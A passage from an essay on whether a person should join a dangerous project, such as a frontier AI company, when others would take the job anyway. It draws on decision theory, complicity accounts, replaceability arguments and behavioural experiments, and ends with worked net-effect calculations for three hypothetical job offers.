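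To decide what to do, people need only multiply the value of each possible result by its probability. Parfit pictures the possible outcomes as a landscape, with better ones higher up. One person can move only along a row or a column, while a group can also move diagonally by changing their choices together. When all 40 specialists apply, they may be in what he calls a flat valley. Refusing alone would make the outcome neither better nor worse, so each should refuse if there is the slightest chance that enough others will.

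If refusing alone does some harm, one of the 40 specialists who refuses alone makes the outcome worse, even though enough of them refusing together would make it better. Suppose a specialist would do ten units of good by steering the project from inside and has no useful work elsewhere. By refusing, she loses up to ten units of good, but she prevents 2,000 units of harm if exactly 20 others refuse. She should therefore refuse if the chance that exactly 20 others refuse is above about one in 200.

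This answers the question about going first that the 1984 principles left open. But if 40 people each correctly judge the chance to be lower than that, they will all apply, and the project will run.

### Regan and the willing co-operators

Donald Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980) illustrates this problem with two people, Whiff and Poof, who each have a button. If both push, the result is worth 10 units of good. If neither pushes, it is worth 6, and if only one pushes, it is worth nothing. When neither pushes, each has done the best he could, given what the other did. Both have followed act utilitarianism, which tells each person to choose the act with the best consequences, but still missed the best outcome.

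Telling everyone to do their part in the best overall plan can go wrong too. If Whiff pushes because the best plan is for both to push, but Poof doesn't, the result is worth nothing. *Co-operative Utilitarianism*, a post on Regan's book, makes the same point about anyone who follows such a rule alone. Regan wanted a theory whose followers, however many there were, would always produce the best results they could as a group, given what everyone else did. He called such a theory adaptable and proved that a theory can't be adaptable if it only tells people which act to choose.

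In his own theory, co-operative utilitarianism, each person first finds out who else is willing and able to co-operate, then does her part in the best plan for that group, taking the behaviour of everyone outside it as given. If 25 of the 40 specialists identify one another as co-operators, the best plan is for at least 21 of them to refuse. If only 12 do and everyone else will apply, their refusals would still leave 88 people for 80 posts, so they would do better to join and steer the project. A specialist who finds nobody to co-operate with does whatever is best on her own.

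Co-operation in Regan's sense requires people to do the right thing, want the best result, understand the situation and hold no false beliefs about one another. If all 40 would gladly refuse together, but each thinks the others care only about the money, all 40 may apply. Open letters and pledges can correct such beliefs.

The main objection is that the theory seems circular. Each person has to know who else is co-operating before she can decide what to do, but the others are waiting to learn the same thing about her. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison had already dismissed the economist Roy Harrod's earlier version of the idea as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan argued at length that his theory is neither, though he conceded that it has a defect.

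Parfit thought the theory extremely complicated, and pointed out that it can't fully explain how people co-operate. He also thought it unnecessary. If two people both want the best outcome and know this about each other, each will expect the other to aim for it, because it stands out. They might still fail if a joker convinced each of them that the other would choose the worse option, but then the joker would be to blame, not their moral theory.

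A recruiter could play the same trick by telling each of the 40 that the other 39 have signed. Parfit is right that no moral theory is at fault here, but the specialists still need to find out whether the recruiter is telling the truth. Regan's first step at least requires them to check, but it includes no method for doing so. Sobel (2010) observes in *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* that Regan deals only with obligations that depend on the facts, not on what people believe.

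### Three decision theories

Regan's co-operators know about one another. Decision theorists disagree about whether a specialist should take the others' choices into account when she can't influence them or find out what they are.

Causal decision theory counts only what a choice causes. A specialist who accepts it treats the other 39 decisions as fixed, though unknown to her, and estimates the chance that exactly 20 of the others will refuse. If each is equally likely to refuse or join, independently of the rest, the chance is about one in eight. If each has only a 10% chance of refusing, it is about one in ten billion. If she has no idea how many will refuse, and thinks every number from 0 to 39 is equally likely, it is one in 40. With the figures above, she should refuse in the first and third cases and join in the second.

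Under evidential decision theory, a choice also matters as evidence, and her decision is slight evidence of how people like her decide. Suppose she would put the chance that the project falls short at 5% if she joined and 6% if she refused. That one percentage point is worth 20 units, twice her steering effect, so under this theory she should refuse even if she is certain that her refusal won't influence anyone.

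Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, treats a choice as the output of a procedure that other people may share. Two calculators working out the same sum show the same answer, although neither affects the other. Similarly, the specialist asks what would happen if everyone who decides as she does refused. If at least 20 of the other 39 decide as she does, the project would stop. If only 12 do and the rest will apply, 13 refusals would leave 87 people for 80 posts, so she should join.

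Evidential and functional decision theory can give different answers when people's choices match for some reason other than shared reasoning. Suppose many of the 40 had the same teacher, who gave them a lasting distaste for this kind of work. Her refusal would suggest that the others share it and will refuse too. But her deciding to refuse doesn't give anyone else the distaste, so the match matters in evidential decision theory but not in functional decision theory. Defenders of evidential decision theory often reply that she can notice the distaste in herself before she decides, and that her decision then gives her no new evidence about the others.

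The table keeps the same stakes, a steering effect of 10 units and a project that adds 2,000.

| What she believes about the other 39 | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly all will probably join, but at least 20 reason exactly as she does | Join | Refuse | Refuse |
| Nearly all will probably join, and their choices match hers only because of a shared background | Join | Refuse, unless she can already tell how the background has affected her | Join |
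| Exactly 20 have refused and won't change their minds | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Twelve reason exactly as she does, and the other 27 will join | Join | Join | Join |

So the theories differ only if she is nearly sure that she won't be pivotal and thinks that the others' choices match hers. Each theory has a well-known weakness. If 40 people all want the project stopped, causal decision theory can still lead them to staff it. Critics say evidential decision theory recommends whichever choice would be good news, even when the choice doesn't cause the good outcome. Functional decision theory has no agreed test for whether two people are using the same procedure.

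For real specialists, the match is probably weak, because people who share a worry still differ in savings, family and nerve. In the second Swiss experiment on immoral work, even participants with high moral concern sought the immoral job 79% of the time. If the 40 behaved similarly, only about eight would refuse. A specialist needs evidence beyond shared misgivings before she treats her choice as a choice for 21 people.

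### People who would join regardless

Carlsmith raises the problem of correlated choices when he discusses whether to work at an institution that does more harm than good. He notes that even if joining would have good effects, it might be wrong under a decision theory that accounts for these correlations, or under one on which people should follow the policy they would have chosen before they knew their own position. He doesn't try to settle this in general, but he has a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the people he knows at AI companies are right to work there.

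Carlsmith is more definite about companies. Someone might say that Anthropic should drop out of the race because it wants every company to do so. He replies that some developers say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does. Their choices don't depend on reasoning like Anthropic's, so Anthropic's decision doesn't determine theirs. He mentions that under some decision theories, Anthropic should perhaps follow the policy those developers would adopt if they had better values, but this seems less natural to him.

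The same limit applies to workers. The 60 specialists without misgivings will join whatever the other 40 do, so a joint refusal can work only because the project needs more than 60 people. It has 80 posts to fill from these 100 specialists, so 21 refusals would leave a post unfilled and stop the project. If universities train 20 more willing specialists, stopping it will take 41 refusals, but only 40 people have misgivings. A joint refusal that would have worked this year may therefore fail in two years, even if nobody changes their mind.

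Regan discusses people who won't co-operate, using the example of a lawn that can stand about 100 crossings a year. If 500 selfish people will cross it regardless, and 500 crossings do all the possible damage, the unselfish people prevent no damage by walking round. The same reasoning applies to a dangerous project that others have already staffed only if the harm is already as great as it can be. If each extra specialist makes the project faster, refusing to join can still prevent some harm.

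### Some join and some refuse

If the 40 can stop the project by refusing, they have little reason to send anyone inside. But many projects would continue more slowly with fewer people. If all 40 refuse such a project, it also loses everyone who would have tried to make it safer.

Suppose the project runs with whatever staff it has, and each missing specialist lowers the risk by 7.5 units, the working figure used earlier. Suppose also that it has ten posts where a worried specialist can reduce the danger, and that n such people lower the risk by 30 × √n units in total, as in the earlier example of safety staff. Nobody without misgivings would use these posts to reduce the danger. The best policy for the 40 is then for some to join and the rest to refuse.

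| How many of the 40 apply | Specialists short | Units removed by the shortage | Units removed by steering | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 4 | 16 | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| 15 | 5 | 37.5 | 95 | 132.5 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 95 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 95 | 95 |

Four people should join. The fourth adds about eight units of benefit by steering the project, slightly more than the 7.5 units of danger she adds by filling a post. A fifth would add only about seven units of benefit. An even split does badly because 20 refusals leave exactly enough people to fill every post.

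The 40 may have no way to discuss who the four should be. One of two methods Regan suggests is to look for a difference between them that everyone can recognise. In his lawn example, a barefoot child does less damage than an adult in studded shoes, so the child should be among those who cross. Among the 40, specialists with safety experience could join while the rest refuse.

The other method is to choose at random. If 1,000 people each cross the lawn with a probability of one in ten, about 100 will cross. If each of the 40 specialists joins with the same probability, four will join on average. The number will vary, but the expected total is about 178 units, only two less than with perfect co-ordination.

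Choosing at random makes it less likely that too many specialists will join, though it may feel like a strange way to make a career decision. If each specialist instead asks herself whether she is unusually well suited to steer the project, far more than four may say yes. With 15 inside, the group removes less risk than if everyone had refused.

It also becomes hard for any one of them to make a difference from inside. *Counterfactual impact when your coworkers share your values*, a forum post about beneficial jobs, points out that the next-best candidate will probably have similar values and skills. If all 40 apply for the ten useful posts, another worried specialist could have done the same work in place of any one of the ten hired. Each hire's steering effect is then close to zero, although the ten together remove 95 units.

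Carlsmith's intuition is only that some people are right to join, which is compatible with a mixed policy. How many should join depends on the project. If each missing specialist removed 30 units instead of 7.5, at most one person should join. If each removed only three, all ten useful posts would be worth filling, and the other 30 specialists should refuse.

### Shares of credit

When no single person makes a difference, a natural approach is to divide the result among everyone who took part. A standard way to do this is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Each person's share is the amount they add when people join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

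Suppose two engineers take on a task that either could do alone. If one had stayed away, the other would still have finished it, so each has a counterfactual effect of 0. The Shapley value averages what each engineer adds over the two orders in which they could join. The first to join adds the whole task and the second adds nothing, so each has a share of one half.

If the task needs both of them, each has a counterfactual effect of 1, because nothing gets done if either is missing. The Shapley shares are still one half each. The counterfactual effects add up to 0 when either person could do the task alone and 2 when both are needed, but Shapley shares always add up to what the group achieved. They are therefore useful for dividing a bonus, or for checking that the members of a group don't claim more in total than the group achieved.

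Shapley values can badly mislead someone deciding what to do, as one of Parfit's rescue examples shows. Five people could help to save 100 miners, but only four are needed. If all five go, each has a share of 20 lives. One of them could instead save ten other people on her own. If she compares 20 with 10, she will join the rescue, and the ten will die needlessly, because the other four could have saved the miners without her. Parfit was criticising a simpler rule that gives everyone an equal part of the result, but the Shapley value gives the same numbers here because the rescuers are interchangeable.

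In the other rescue, only four people are available and all four are needed to save the 100 miners, so each has a share of 25 lives. One of them could save 50 people elsewhere. If she compares 25 with 50, she will leave, and 100 miners will die so that she can save 50 others. Deciding by her share leads to the wrong choice in both cases. She should compare the counterfactual impact of her options instead.

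The specialists can make the same mistake. In the version where the project can't run with fewer than 80, if all 40 refuse, they prevent 2,000 units of risk together, and each has a Shapley share of 50 units. A specialist who thinks every number of refusals among the other 39 is equally likely would also expect her refusal to prevent 50 units, because it has a one in 40 chance of deciding whether the project runs. The two figures agree because the Shapley calculation also makes her equally likely to arrive in any position, including 21st. If she learns that the other 39 have signed, the expected effect of her refusal falls to zero. Her Shapley share of a successful joint refusal would still be 50 units, because the calculation splits the 2,000 equally among 40 interchangeable people and doesn't account for what the others have already decided.

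## Responsibility that the sum of effects leaves out

A specialist who knows that the other 39 have signed can be sure that her signature changes nothing and still feel that she shouldn't sign. The sum of effects leaves out that feeling. Bernard Williams told George's story to argue that the feeling isn't necessarily a mistake.

### George's commitments

Utilitarians hold people responsible for what they could have prevented as well as for what they do. On this view, if George could have slowed chemical weapons research by taking the job, refusing it makes him responsible for the extra weapons his keener rival produces. Williams called this negative responsibility and countered it with the ordinary idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves.

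George has built part of his life around opposing chemical warfare. A utilitarian can count this commitment only as one man's distress, to be weighed against his wife's worries and the rival's zeal. If the total favours the job, George has to set his commitment aside. Williams called this an attack on integrity, arguing that it cuts a person off from his own actions by making them depend on what other people are about to do rather than on what he believes.

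Williams didn't claim that such commitments always outweigh other considerations. In his other example, a traveller called Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot 20 villagers. The captain will free 19 of them if Jim shoots one, and will otherwise have all 20 shot. Williams thought Jim should probably shoot. MacAskill explains that Williams's objection was that utilitarianism makes the answer too obvious and can't account for Jim's feeling torn. Williams was more doubtful that George should take the job, and thought many of us would wonder whether taking it could be right at all.

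Most jobs on dangerous projects resemble George's case more than Jim's. Jim acts once, for people in front of him who are begging him to accept. George would have to work on weapons every day for years, for strangers who might or might not be safer as a result.

### Clean hands and other people's safety

A consequentialist can reply that George is putting his view of himself ahead of other people's welfare. If his rival develops a deadlier gas than George would have, the people it kills suffer for George's integrity. The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this attitude in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, and named it after Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who had said that lies might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. As an absolute rule, this attitude would forbid telling a small lie to prevent a massacre.

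Williams answered part of this charge in a later essay on moral self-indulgence. A man can refuse to make weapons because he cares about what weapons do, without thinking about his own purity. He is self-indulgent only if he cares instead about being the kind of person who refuses. This is a fair defence of George's motives, but it doesn't help the victims, because the more zealous chemist takes the job whatever George's reasons for refusing.

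How strong the reply is therefore depends on how much refusing would harm other people. If a safety researcher would remove 100 units of risk that nobody else would remove, her refusal on grounds of integrity exposes others to a real danger. But the sum of effects is often close to zero, or so uncertain that she can't tell whether joining would help. She can then act on her commitments without asking anyone else to accept harm as a result.

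### Shooting the hitman's victim first

80,000 Hours points out that if a hitman is about to shoot someone, it is still wrong, on most non-consequentialist theories, to shoot the victim yourself just beforehand. The victim would have died at almost the same moment anyway, so your shot makes almost no difference to the outcome. But you have killed somebody, whereas a bystander who could have stopped the hitman and didn't has only failed to prevent a killing. Many people think doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it, even when the results are the same.

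This distinction changes what goes into the sum. The added work, a, includes a deduction for the worker the newcomer displaces. Someone who cares about the harm a person does herself would not make that deduction, so she would count a newcomer with no quality gap as doing one full worker's worth of harm, or 7.5 risk units at the working figure used earlier. Similarly, she would not reduce the harm done by the person who shoots the hitman's victim first just because the hitman would have killed the victim anyway.

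It's less clear that taking a job resembles pulling a trigger. The hitman intends a death, whereas an engineer at a frontier AI company intends to build a product. Any catastrophe would be unintended and would depend on many other people's decisions. George would be closer to the hitman, since chemical weapons are made to kill people. Still, most people think it wrong to impose a serious risk on others without their consent, even if no harm results, as when a drunk driver gets home safely.

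80,000 Hours adds that harmful work may damage a person's character and reputation, or encourage others to do the same. These are effects, so a consequentialist should count them too, under the sum's existing terms s, o and f. Anyone who includes them there and also treats them as a separate moral objection counts them twice.

### MacAskill's replies

In his essay on replaceability, MacAskill defends people who take a morally controversial job, such as one in an oil or arms company, to give much of their salary to charity. He doesn't defend what he calls reprehensible careers, such as working as a hitman or a concentration camp guard. He asks which career is best by altruistic standards and leaves aside what anyone is obliged to do.

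MacAskill answers the objection from harm by arguing that the petrochemical engineer makes nobody worse off if she causes no more emissions than her replacement would have, and makes some people better off if she gives away her salary. He argues that the world's poorest people, if they were well informed, would ask her to take the job. He compares her to Jim, who saves 19 people by shooting a man who was going to die anyway.

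The hitman example doesn't refute this, because shooting the victim first helps nobody. The two examples suggest that "it would have happened anyway" can't justify doing harm by itself, but might help justify it when the people at risk also gain something.

This reply suits a global catastrophe better than many harmful jobs, because nearly everyone shares the danger. If a recruit lowers the total risk by joining an AI company, she lowers almost everybody's chance of dying in the disaster, so they would all have a reason to want her there. The difficulty is that the reply requires them to be well informed. Jim's villagers know what the captain has offered, but nobody knows the true values of s and h, so a recruit who says that the public would thank her is relying on her own estimate.

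A person may also cause less harm in total than her replacement but harm different people. MacAskill's example is a trader who speculates on wheat, which makes prices less stable and hurts the poor. He compares a trader who avoids the worst trades to someone who diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one. If she does at least as much damage as her replacement, the better comparison is with a pilot who destroys an ammunition factory and foresees that some civilians will die. He thinks that can be acceptable only if the benefit is much greater than the harm, so it wouldn't be right to kill 100 civilians to save 101.

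So by MacAskill's own standard, a recruit whose work adds to the danger can't justify joining just by showing that s is slightly larger than a × h. He doesn't say what ratio would be enough.

MacAskill's real-life case is Oskar Schindler, who used the money from his factories to save the lives of 1,200 Jews. MacAskill says that anyone who objects to working for an immoral organisation has to explain why Schindler acted admirably. This is a serious problem for an absolute rule against such work. It is less helpful to someone deciding whether to accept a job, because we admire Schindler knowing how his story ended. Many others must have told themselves that they were doing some good inside the Nazi economy, and most of them saved nobody.

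On integrity, MacAskill grants that Williams may be right about George but denies that most people are in George's position. Many graduates have no deep commitment against the job in question, or are still working out what their commitments are. Others have a commitment that rests on a mistake. A climate campaigner may be revolted by the idea of working for an oil company because its employees usually make climate change worse. But if she could do more to limit climate change by taking the job and donating her pay, integrity requires her to revise that feeling. Friedrich Engels hated his job at a capitalist firm but kept it to support Karl Marx's work, and MacAskill thinks Engels showed more integrity than if he had refused.

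This last argument may also undermine MacAskill's concession to Williams about George. George presumably opposes chemical weapons because they kill people horribly. If he could slow the research by taking the job, his refusal looks like the same mistake as the campaigner's. To defend George, one has to say that he is committed to having no part in making such weapons, whatever other people do. A person considering a job can find out which sort of commitment she has by asking whether she would still feel she had betrayed something if she knew that joining would lower the danger. If not, her objection was about effects, and she should decide by the sum of effects.

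In the later article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, MacAskill (2017) argues more cautiously that people should almost never take work that directly does serious harm, even when it appears to do more good than harm overall.

### Taking part in what others do

Complicity is moral responsibility for contributing to a wrong that others commit. Philosophers disagree about what makes someone complicit, and two accounts lead to quite different conclusions about people who work at the same company.

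Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that a person is accountable for what a group does if she intentionally takes part in it, regardless of how much difference she makes. One of his main examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made much difference, and the city was already burning when many of them dropped their bombs. If people were accountable only for the difference they made, hardly any of the airmen would be accountable for anything, although together they destroyed a city. Kutz thinks each airman is accountable for the raid because he meant to do his part in it.

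The intention he requires is fairly minimal. A navigator who disliked the plan and only wanted to get home still intended to navigate the bomber to Dresden. An infiltrator who deliberately steered it off course would not be accountable, because he would not have been doing his part. A participant is accountable for joining in, even if someone else would have taken their place.

Chiara Lepora, a doctor who worked in humanitarian aid, and the philosopher Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). The degree depends on how bad the main wrong is, how responsible the person is for her own part in it, how much that part contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoers' purpose. In their view, a contribution can count even if the wrong would have gone ahead without it, as long as the wrong might have depended on it.

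Lepora and Goodin also think that a person can be complicit and still be doing the right thing. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of those responsible fled to Zaire with the refugees and took control of the camps there. Aid workers who fed the refugees were also feeding the killers and helping them to regroup. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières pulled out within months, while other sections stayed longer. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the aid workers who stayed were complicit to some degree, but their complicity had to be weighed against the lives they were saving.

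### A safety researcher and an engineer

Suppose a safety researcher and an engineer who makes models more capable both work at a company that is exposing the world to an unjustified risk. For Kutz, if their shared project is to build and release a powerful AI system, both are accountable for the risk because both are doing their part in it. The researcher can't excuse herself by saying that she lowered the risk, any more than an airman could by saying that he had made the raid more accurate. She could avoid accountability only if her work weren't really part of the project, for example if she were an outside evaluator trying to find out whether governments should stop it.

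Kutz allows that people may deserve different responses depending on their roles, so he need not blame the two equally. But both are accountable for the same thing. Lepora and Goodin's questions separate them more clearly:

| Question | Capability engineer | Safety researcher |
|---|---|---|
| How responsible is she for her own part? | Fully, if she chose the job freely and knew of the danger | Just as much, and she can hardly claim ignorance of a danger she studies |
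| How much does she contribute? | A lot, since making the system more powerful is her job | Usually less, but a lot if the company can't release the system without her team's approval |
| How far does she share the project's purpose? | Usually completely | Partly, since she may wish that nobody were building the system |

On this account, the researcher is usually less complicit than the engineers who trained the model. But a researcher who signs off on a dangerous model can be more complicit than any one of those engineers, because the approval may contribute more to its release.

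Lepora and Goodin's account is more useful to a person choosing between the two jobs, because Kutz judges both nearly the same. Kutz better explains why the engineer can't dismiss the question of her responsibility by saying that someone else would take her place.

Both accounts require a judgement about whether the project itself is wrong, which adding up effects does not, because nobody can be complicit without a wrong to be complicit in. Carlsmith thinks Anthropic is probably good for the world, and if the company is right to build what it builds, its staff are not complicit in a wrong by helping. If he is mistaken, they may be complicit even in years when no harm occurs, because exposing people to the risk is itself wrong. So a recruit who cares about complicity has to judge the whole company, even if her own effect on it would be tiny.

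### Eight people and eight mice

Economists have tested whether people behave worse when someone else would do the harm anyway. In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019) offered 252 people in Bonn, most of them students, €10 each to agree to the killing of healthy mice. They showed participants a video of mice dying in gas. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would all have died without the experiment, but participants learned this only afterwards.

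Of the 124 people who each decided alone about one mouse, 46.0% took the money. The other 128 decided in groups of eight, without seeing one another's choices. If anyone in a group took the money, all eight of its mice died. In these groups, 58.6% of people took the money, and every mouse died. The comparison probably understates the effect of deciding in a group, because a decisive refusal there would have saved eight mice instead of one.

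The researchers also asked each group member how likely it was that the other seven had all refused. The less likely people thought this was, the more often they took the money. Still, 17.9% of those who were certain that they couldn't save the mice kept to their principles and gave up the €10.

A second experiment with 481 people replaced the mice with a donation. Each person could keep €10 or give €15 to a charity for children with cancer. Of the 121 who decided alone, 39.7% kept the money. Another 120 decided in groups of eight, where the group's whole €120 donation was lost if even one person kept the money. In these groups, 58.3% kept it. When the groups unexpectedly had to choose again, the share who kept the money rose by 12.5 percentage points, while the share among people deciding alone hardly changed.

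In a third version, 240 people took turns and could see what those before them had done. Of these, 72.1% kept the money. Once somebody had destroyed the donation, about 95% of the people after them kept the money. Only two of the 30 groups gave anything to the charity.

In the groups that decided at the same time, a person had roughly a 0.2% chance of being pivotal, but participants thought the chance was far higher. The researchers also asked 87 observers who had no stake in the outcome, and they gave about the same estimates as the participants. This suggests that people had not talked themselves into believing that their choice didn't matter. Most of those who took the money because others would destroy the donation were right about the others.

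### When a norm weakens the excuse

Bartling and Özdemir (2023), in *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, ran experiments on what they call the replacement excuse. They compared how people treat a selfish opportunity when another participant could take it instead and when nobody else could. An earlier version, *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), reported that people didn't use the excuse when a social norm already classed the selfish act as immoral, but became more selfish when there was no such norm. The published version reports only that the data are consistent with a clear norm limiting the excuse.

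This may help to reconcile their results with those of the mouse experiment. Nearly half of the people who decided alone were willing to have a mouse killed for €10, so the norm against it can't have been very strong. If norms do work this way, "someone else will do it" should tempt a doctor asked to carry out an execution less than an engineer asked to train a larger model. Doctors' professional associations forbid them to take part in executions, while many of the engineer's friends may admire her work. This prediction is a guess from laboratory results, and nobody has tested it on AI staff.

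The conditions of an experiment can also produce effects that look like moral decline. In a 2013 study, Falk and Szech seemed to show that trading in a market makes people more willing to have a mouse killed. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir reproduced the main effect but found that it came from repeating the decision, not from the market. The later comparisons between individuals and groups don't have this flaw, because individuals and groups each decided once before anyone repeated the choice.

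### How much blame a replacement takes away

How replaceable someone is also affects how responsible others hold them. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, ran three online experiments with 100 people each. Half of each group read about a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. All three had helped to finish the ship. Participants rated how responsible each was, from 0 to 100, knowing how many other villagers could have done the same job.

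The researchers predicted that ratings would fall as the chance of finding a replacement rose. If there are n possible replacements, and each would have been available with probability p, that chance is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With three replacements, the chance that at least one is free is about 98% if each is 75% likely to be free, and 58% if each is 25% likely. The formula implies that the first replacement should matter more than the third, and it did.

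In the second experiment, the researchers varied how busy the replacements were. A craftsperson with four busy replacements got an average responsibility rating of 69.5, and one with four who were mostly free got 63.3. The model they fitted to these answers predicts about 77 for someone with no possible replacement and about 64 for someone certain to have one. People therefore reduced a fully replaceable worker's responsibility by about a sixth, even though her counterfactual impact would be zero. A sizeable minority ignored replacements, reasoning that the ship needed all three trades and all three had turned up.

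The outcomes were all good, so the experiments measured something closer to credit than to blame. Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to follow the same pattern, and cite earlier work that fits. But the other half of the participants judged gears in a machine, with spare gears as the replacements, and their ratings fell in much the same way. Since a gear can't be guilty of anything, participants seem to have been judging how much the outcome depended on a part, which is different from judging whether a person did wrong.

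### What experiments can't settle

About 82% of the participants who were certain that they couldn't save the mice took the money. A consequentialist can say that they chose correctly, since the mice would die anyway and €10 is worth having, while a follower of Kutz can say that they joined in a killing. The two agree on what the participants did, so a larger sample wouldn't settle their disagreement. Knowing that most people assign a replaceable worker five-sixths of the usual responsibility wouldn't settle it either, because most people might be wrong.

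The findings are more useful as evidence about effects. They suggest that a belief in one's own powerlessness spreads, because each person who acts on it makes it truer for the rest. They also suggest that a refusal that strengthens a norm could make the excuse less tempting to the next candidate, and this effect would be part of the refusal value, f.

Some people who have used the excuse later reject it. Andrew Fastow, the finance chief who went to prison for helping to hide Enron's losses, said that if he had refused, the company would have found someone else, "but that doesn't excuse it". Falk and colleagues quote him alongside Boris Johnson, who as British foreign secretary told Parliament in 2016 that if Britain stopped selling arms to Saudi Arabia, other Western countries with fewer scruples would happily take its place. Johnson was making the older chemist's argument on behalf of a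 country. Fastow came to reject the argument and Johnson didn't, which doesn't prove either of them right, but Fastow was no longer benefiting from it.

### Deciding without a settled moral view

Few people with a job offer will resolve these disputes before they have to answer it. MacAskill (2019) notes in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* that some philosophers think we should take moral uncertainty into account much as we do uncertainty about facts. There are several ways to do this when deciding whether to join a dangerous project.

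One option is to treat the moral objection as a bar, and rule out some jobs before weighing their effects. This makes most sense where the work is meant to hurt people, as with a weapon designed for use against civilians. A clever recruiter can't talk a candidate out of a bar, which is an advantage. But a bar drawn too widely would rule out what Schindler did. A bar on every job at a frontier AI company would also exclude a safety researcher who lowers the risk to everyone, and few of the views described here clearly require a bar that broad.

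She can instead weigh the objection against the good she would do. Suppose a job has a steering effect of 12 units, an added share of 0.7, no quality gap and an h (the harm from her own work) of 7.5, and that she would give up nothing by taking it. The ordinary sum is 12 − (0.7 × 7.5) = 6.75, which favours joining. On a stricter view, she must count all the harm from her own work, with no deduction for her replacement, and double it because she is the one doing it. The result is then 12 − (2 × 7.5) = −3. If she thinks the two views equally likely, the average is about 1.9 and she should still join. She should refuse if she is more than about 69% confident in the stricter view.

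The doubling is arbitrary, and a unit on one moral view may not be worth the same as a unit on another. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty haven't agreed on how to compare them. Still, the example shows that a modest moral objection will reverse a close result but not a lopsided one, which fits MacAskill's remark about the 101 civilians.

The objections can also be a sign that she has made a mistake. Almost anyone with an offer from a harmful employer can argue that someone worse would do the job, and the argument gives them a reason to take the salary. Because it is so convenient, she should check its assumptions more carefully than usual. She might ask whether she would accept it from a friend who was joining a tobacco company, and whether it would still persuade her at half the pay. She might also ask whether she would turn down a job at a charity because the next candidate could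 do that work too.

Refusing can also be convenient. It may win her friends' admiration and spare her a difficult job, and she will never have to find out whether she could have changed anything. It's therefore worth showing her estimates of s and h to someone who gains nothing whether she joins or refuses, before she tells them which she prefers.

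## Three complete calculations

Three imaginary people have offers from frontier AI companies. Each writes down a figure for every term of the sum, s − (a × h) − o − f, so that a friend can check the estimates. The first is an engineer who would make models more capable, the second is a safety researcher who would join a company that cares little about safety, and the third is a specialist in large training runs whose skills the company could hardly find elsewhere. Their figures are invented only to show the method, and all cover the same three years.

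| | Capability engineer | Safety researcher | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added share (r) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Quality gap (g) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Added work (a = r + g) | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Harm per worker (h) | 7.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| Harm of the added work (a × h) | 6 | 2.2 | 10.5 |
| Steering effect (s) | 1 | 12 | 10 |
| Outside value (o) | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Refusal value (f) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |
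| **Net effect of joining** | **−7.1** | **+5.7** | **−12.5** |

**The engineer** should refuse. Even if she had no useful work elsewhere and nobody noticed her refusal, joining would add five units of risk. 80,000 Hours similarly advises against jobs whose main effect is to speed up powerful AI, and extends that advice to sales, marketing and operations, unless the applicant has great trust in the company's leaders.

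If the engineer believes her company is ten percentage points safer than its rivals, and that they won't speed up in response, the earlier race example gives h = −7.5 and her result becomes +4.9.

The sum omits what she might learn in the job that would help her do safety work later. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours argues that one more person barely speeds up the field, since about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, in 2021. The adviser adds that what that person learns could be very useful to safety. On this argument, the job is worth taking if what she learns there lets her remove over 7.1 more units afterwards than what she would have learned in her best alternative. 80,000 Hours doesn't rule the argument out, but it is wary because people can use it to excuse unethical work, and it recommends looking hard for the same skills elsewhere.

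**The safety researcher** should join. Her h is low because the product teams would use only some of her work, and her s is high because the company would probably leave the post empty without her. At a company with 120 safety staff and a good runner-up, her s might be 3, and the result would be −3.3.

**The specialist** should refuse, although she would remove almost as much risk from inside as the safety researcher. Because she is so hard to replace, her work would add 10.5 units of risk. Refusing would also remove an expected ten units, since she thinks it has a 1% chance of removing 1,000, roughly what a five-week delay would remove at the rate used earlier.

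Early in 2026, Alex Turner made a similar guess about who has influence when he wanted Google to stop serving US immigration agencies. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) judged that Google wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might listen if a few people it couldn't easily replace were ready to quit. He placed his hopes in one of them, Jeff Dean, the chief scientist. Turner's campaign soon broadened to Google's military AI deal, but Dean was still at the company when Google signed it, so nobody found out what effect his leaving would have had.

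The specialist's answer doesn't depend on that 1%, because her result is still −2.5 with f at zero. With f at 10, she would need an s of 22.5 to break even. If a written veto over releases would raise her s above that, she can offer to join the company in exchange for one.

### When replacement decides the answer

Suppose another engineer has an offer to split her time between training models and monitoring them. For her, g = 0.2, h = 7.5, s = 8, o = 2 and f = 0.5, but r is uncertain.

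| Assumption about the work she adds | Added work (a) | Net effect of joining |
|---|---|---|
| None, because "someone else will do it" | 0 | +5.5 |
| r = 0.4 | 0.6 | +1.0 |
| r = 0.9 | 1.1 | −2.75 |
| A full extra worker, r = 1 | 1.2 | −3.5 |

She breaks even at an r of about 0.53. Both 0.4 and 0.9 are believable for a research engineer.

80,000 Hours thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. Following that advice means setting r at 1, which leaves the signs unchanged for all three people in the first table. In the engineer's case, that assumption would decide the answer. If she can't narrow r down and thinks every value from 0.4 to 0.9 is equally likely, she can use the average, 0.65. The result is −0.9, a weak reason to refuse.

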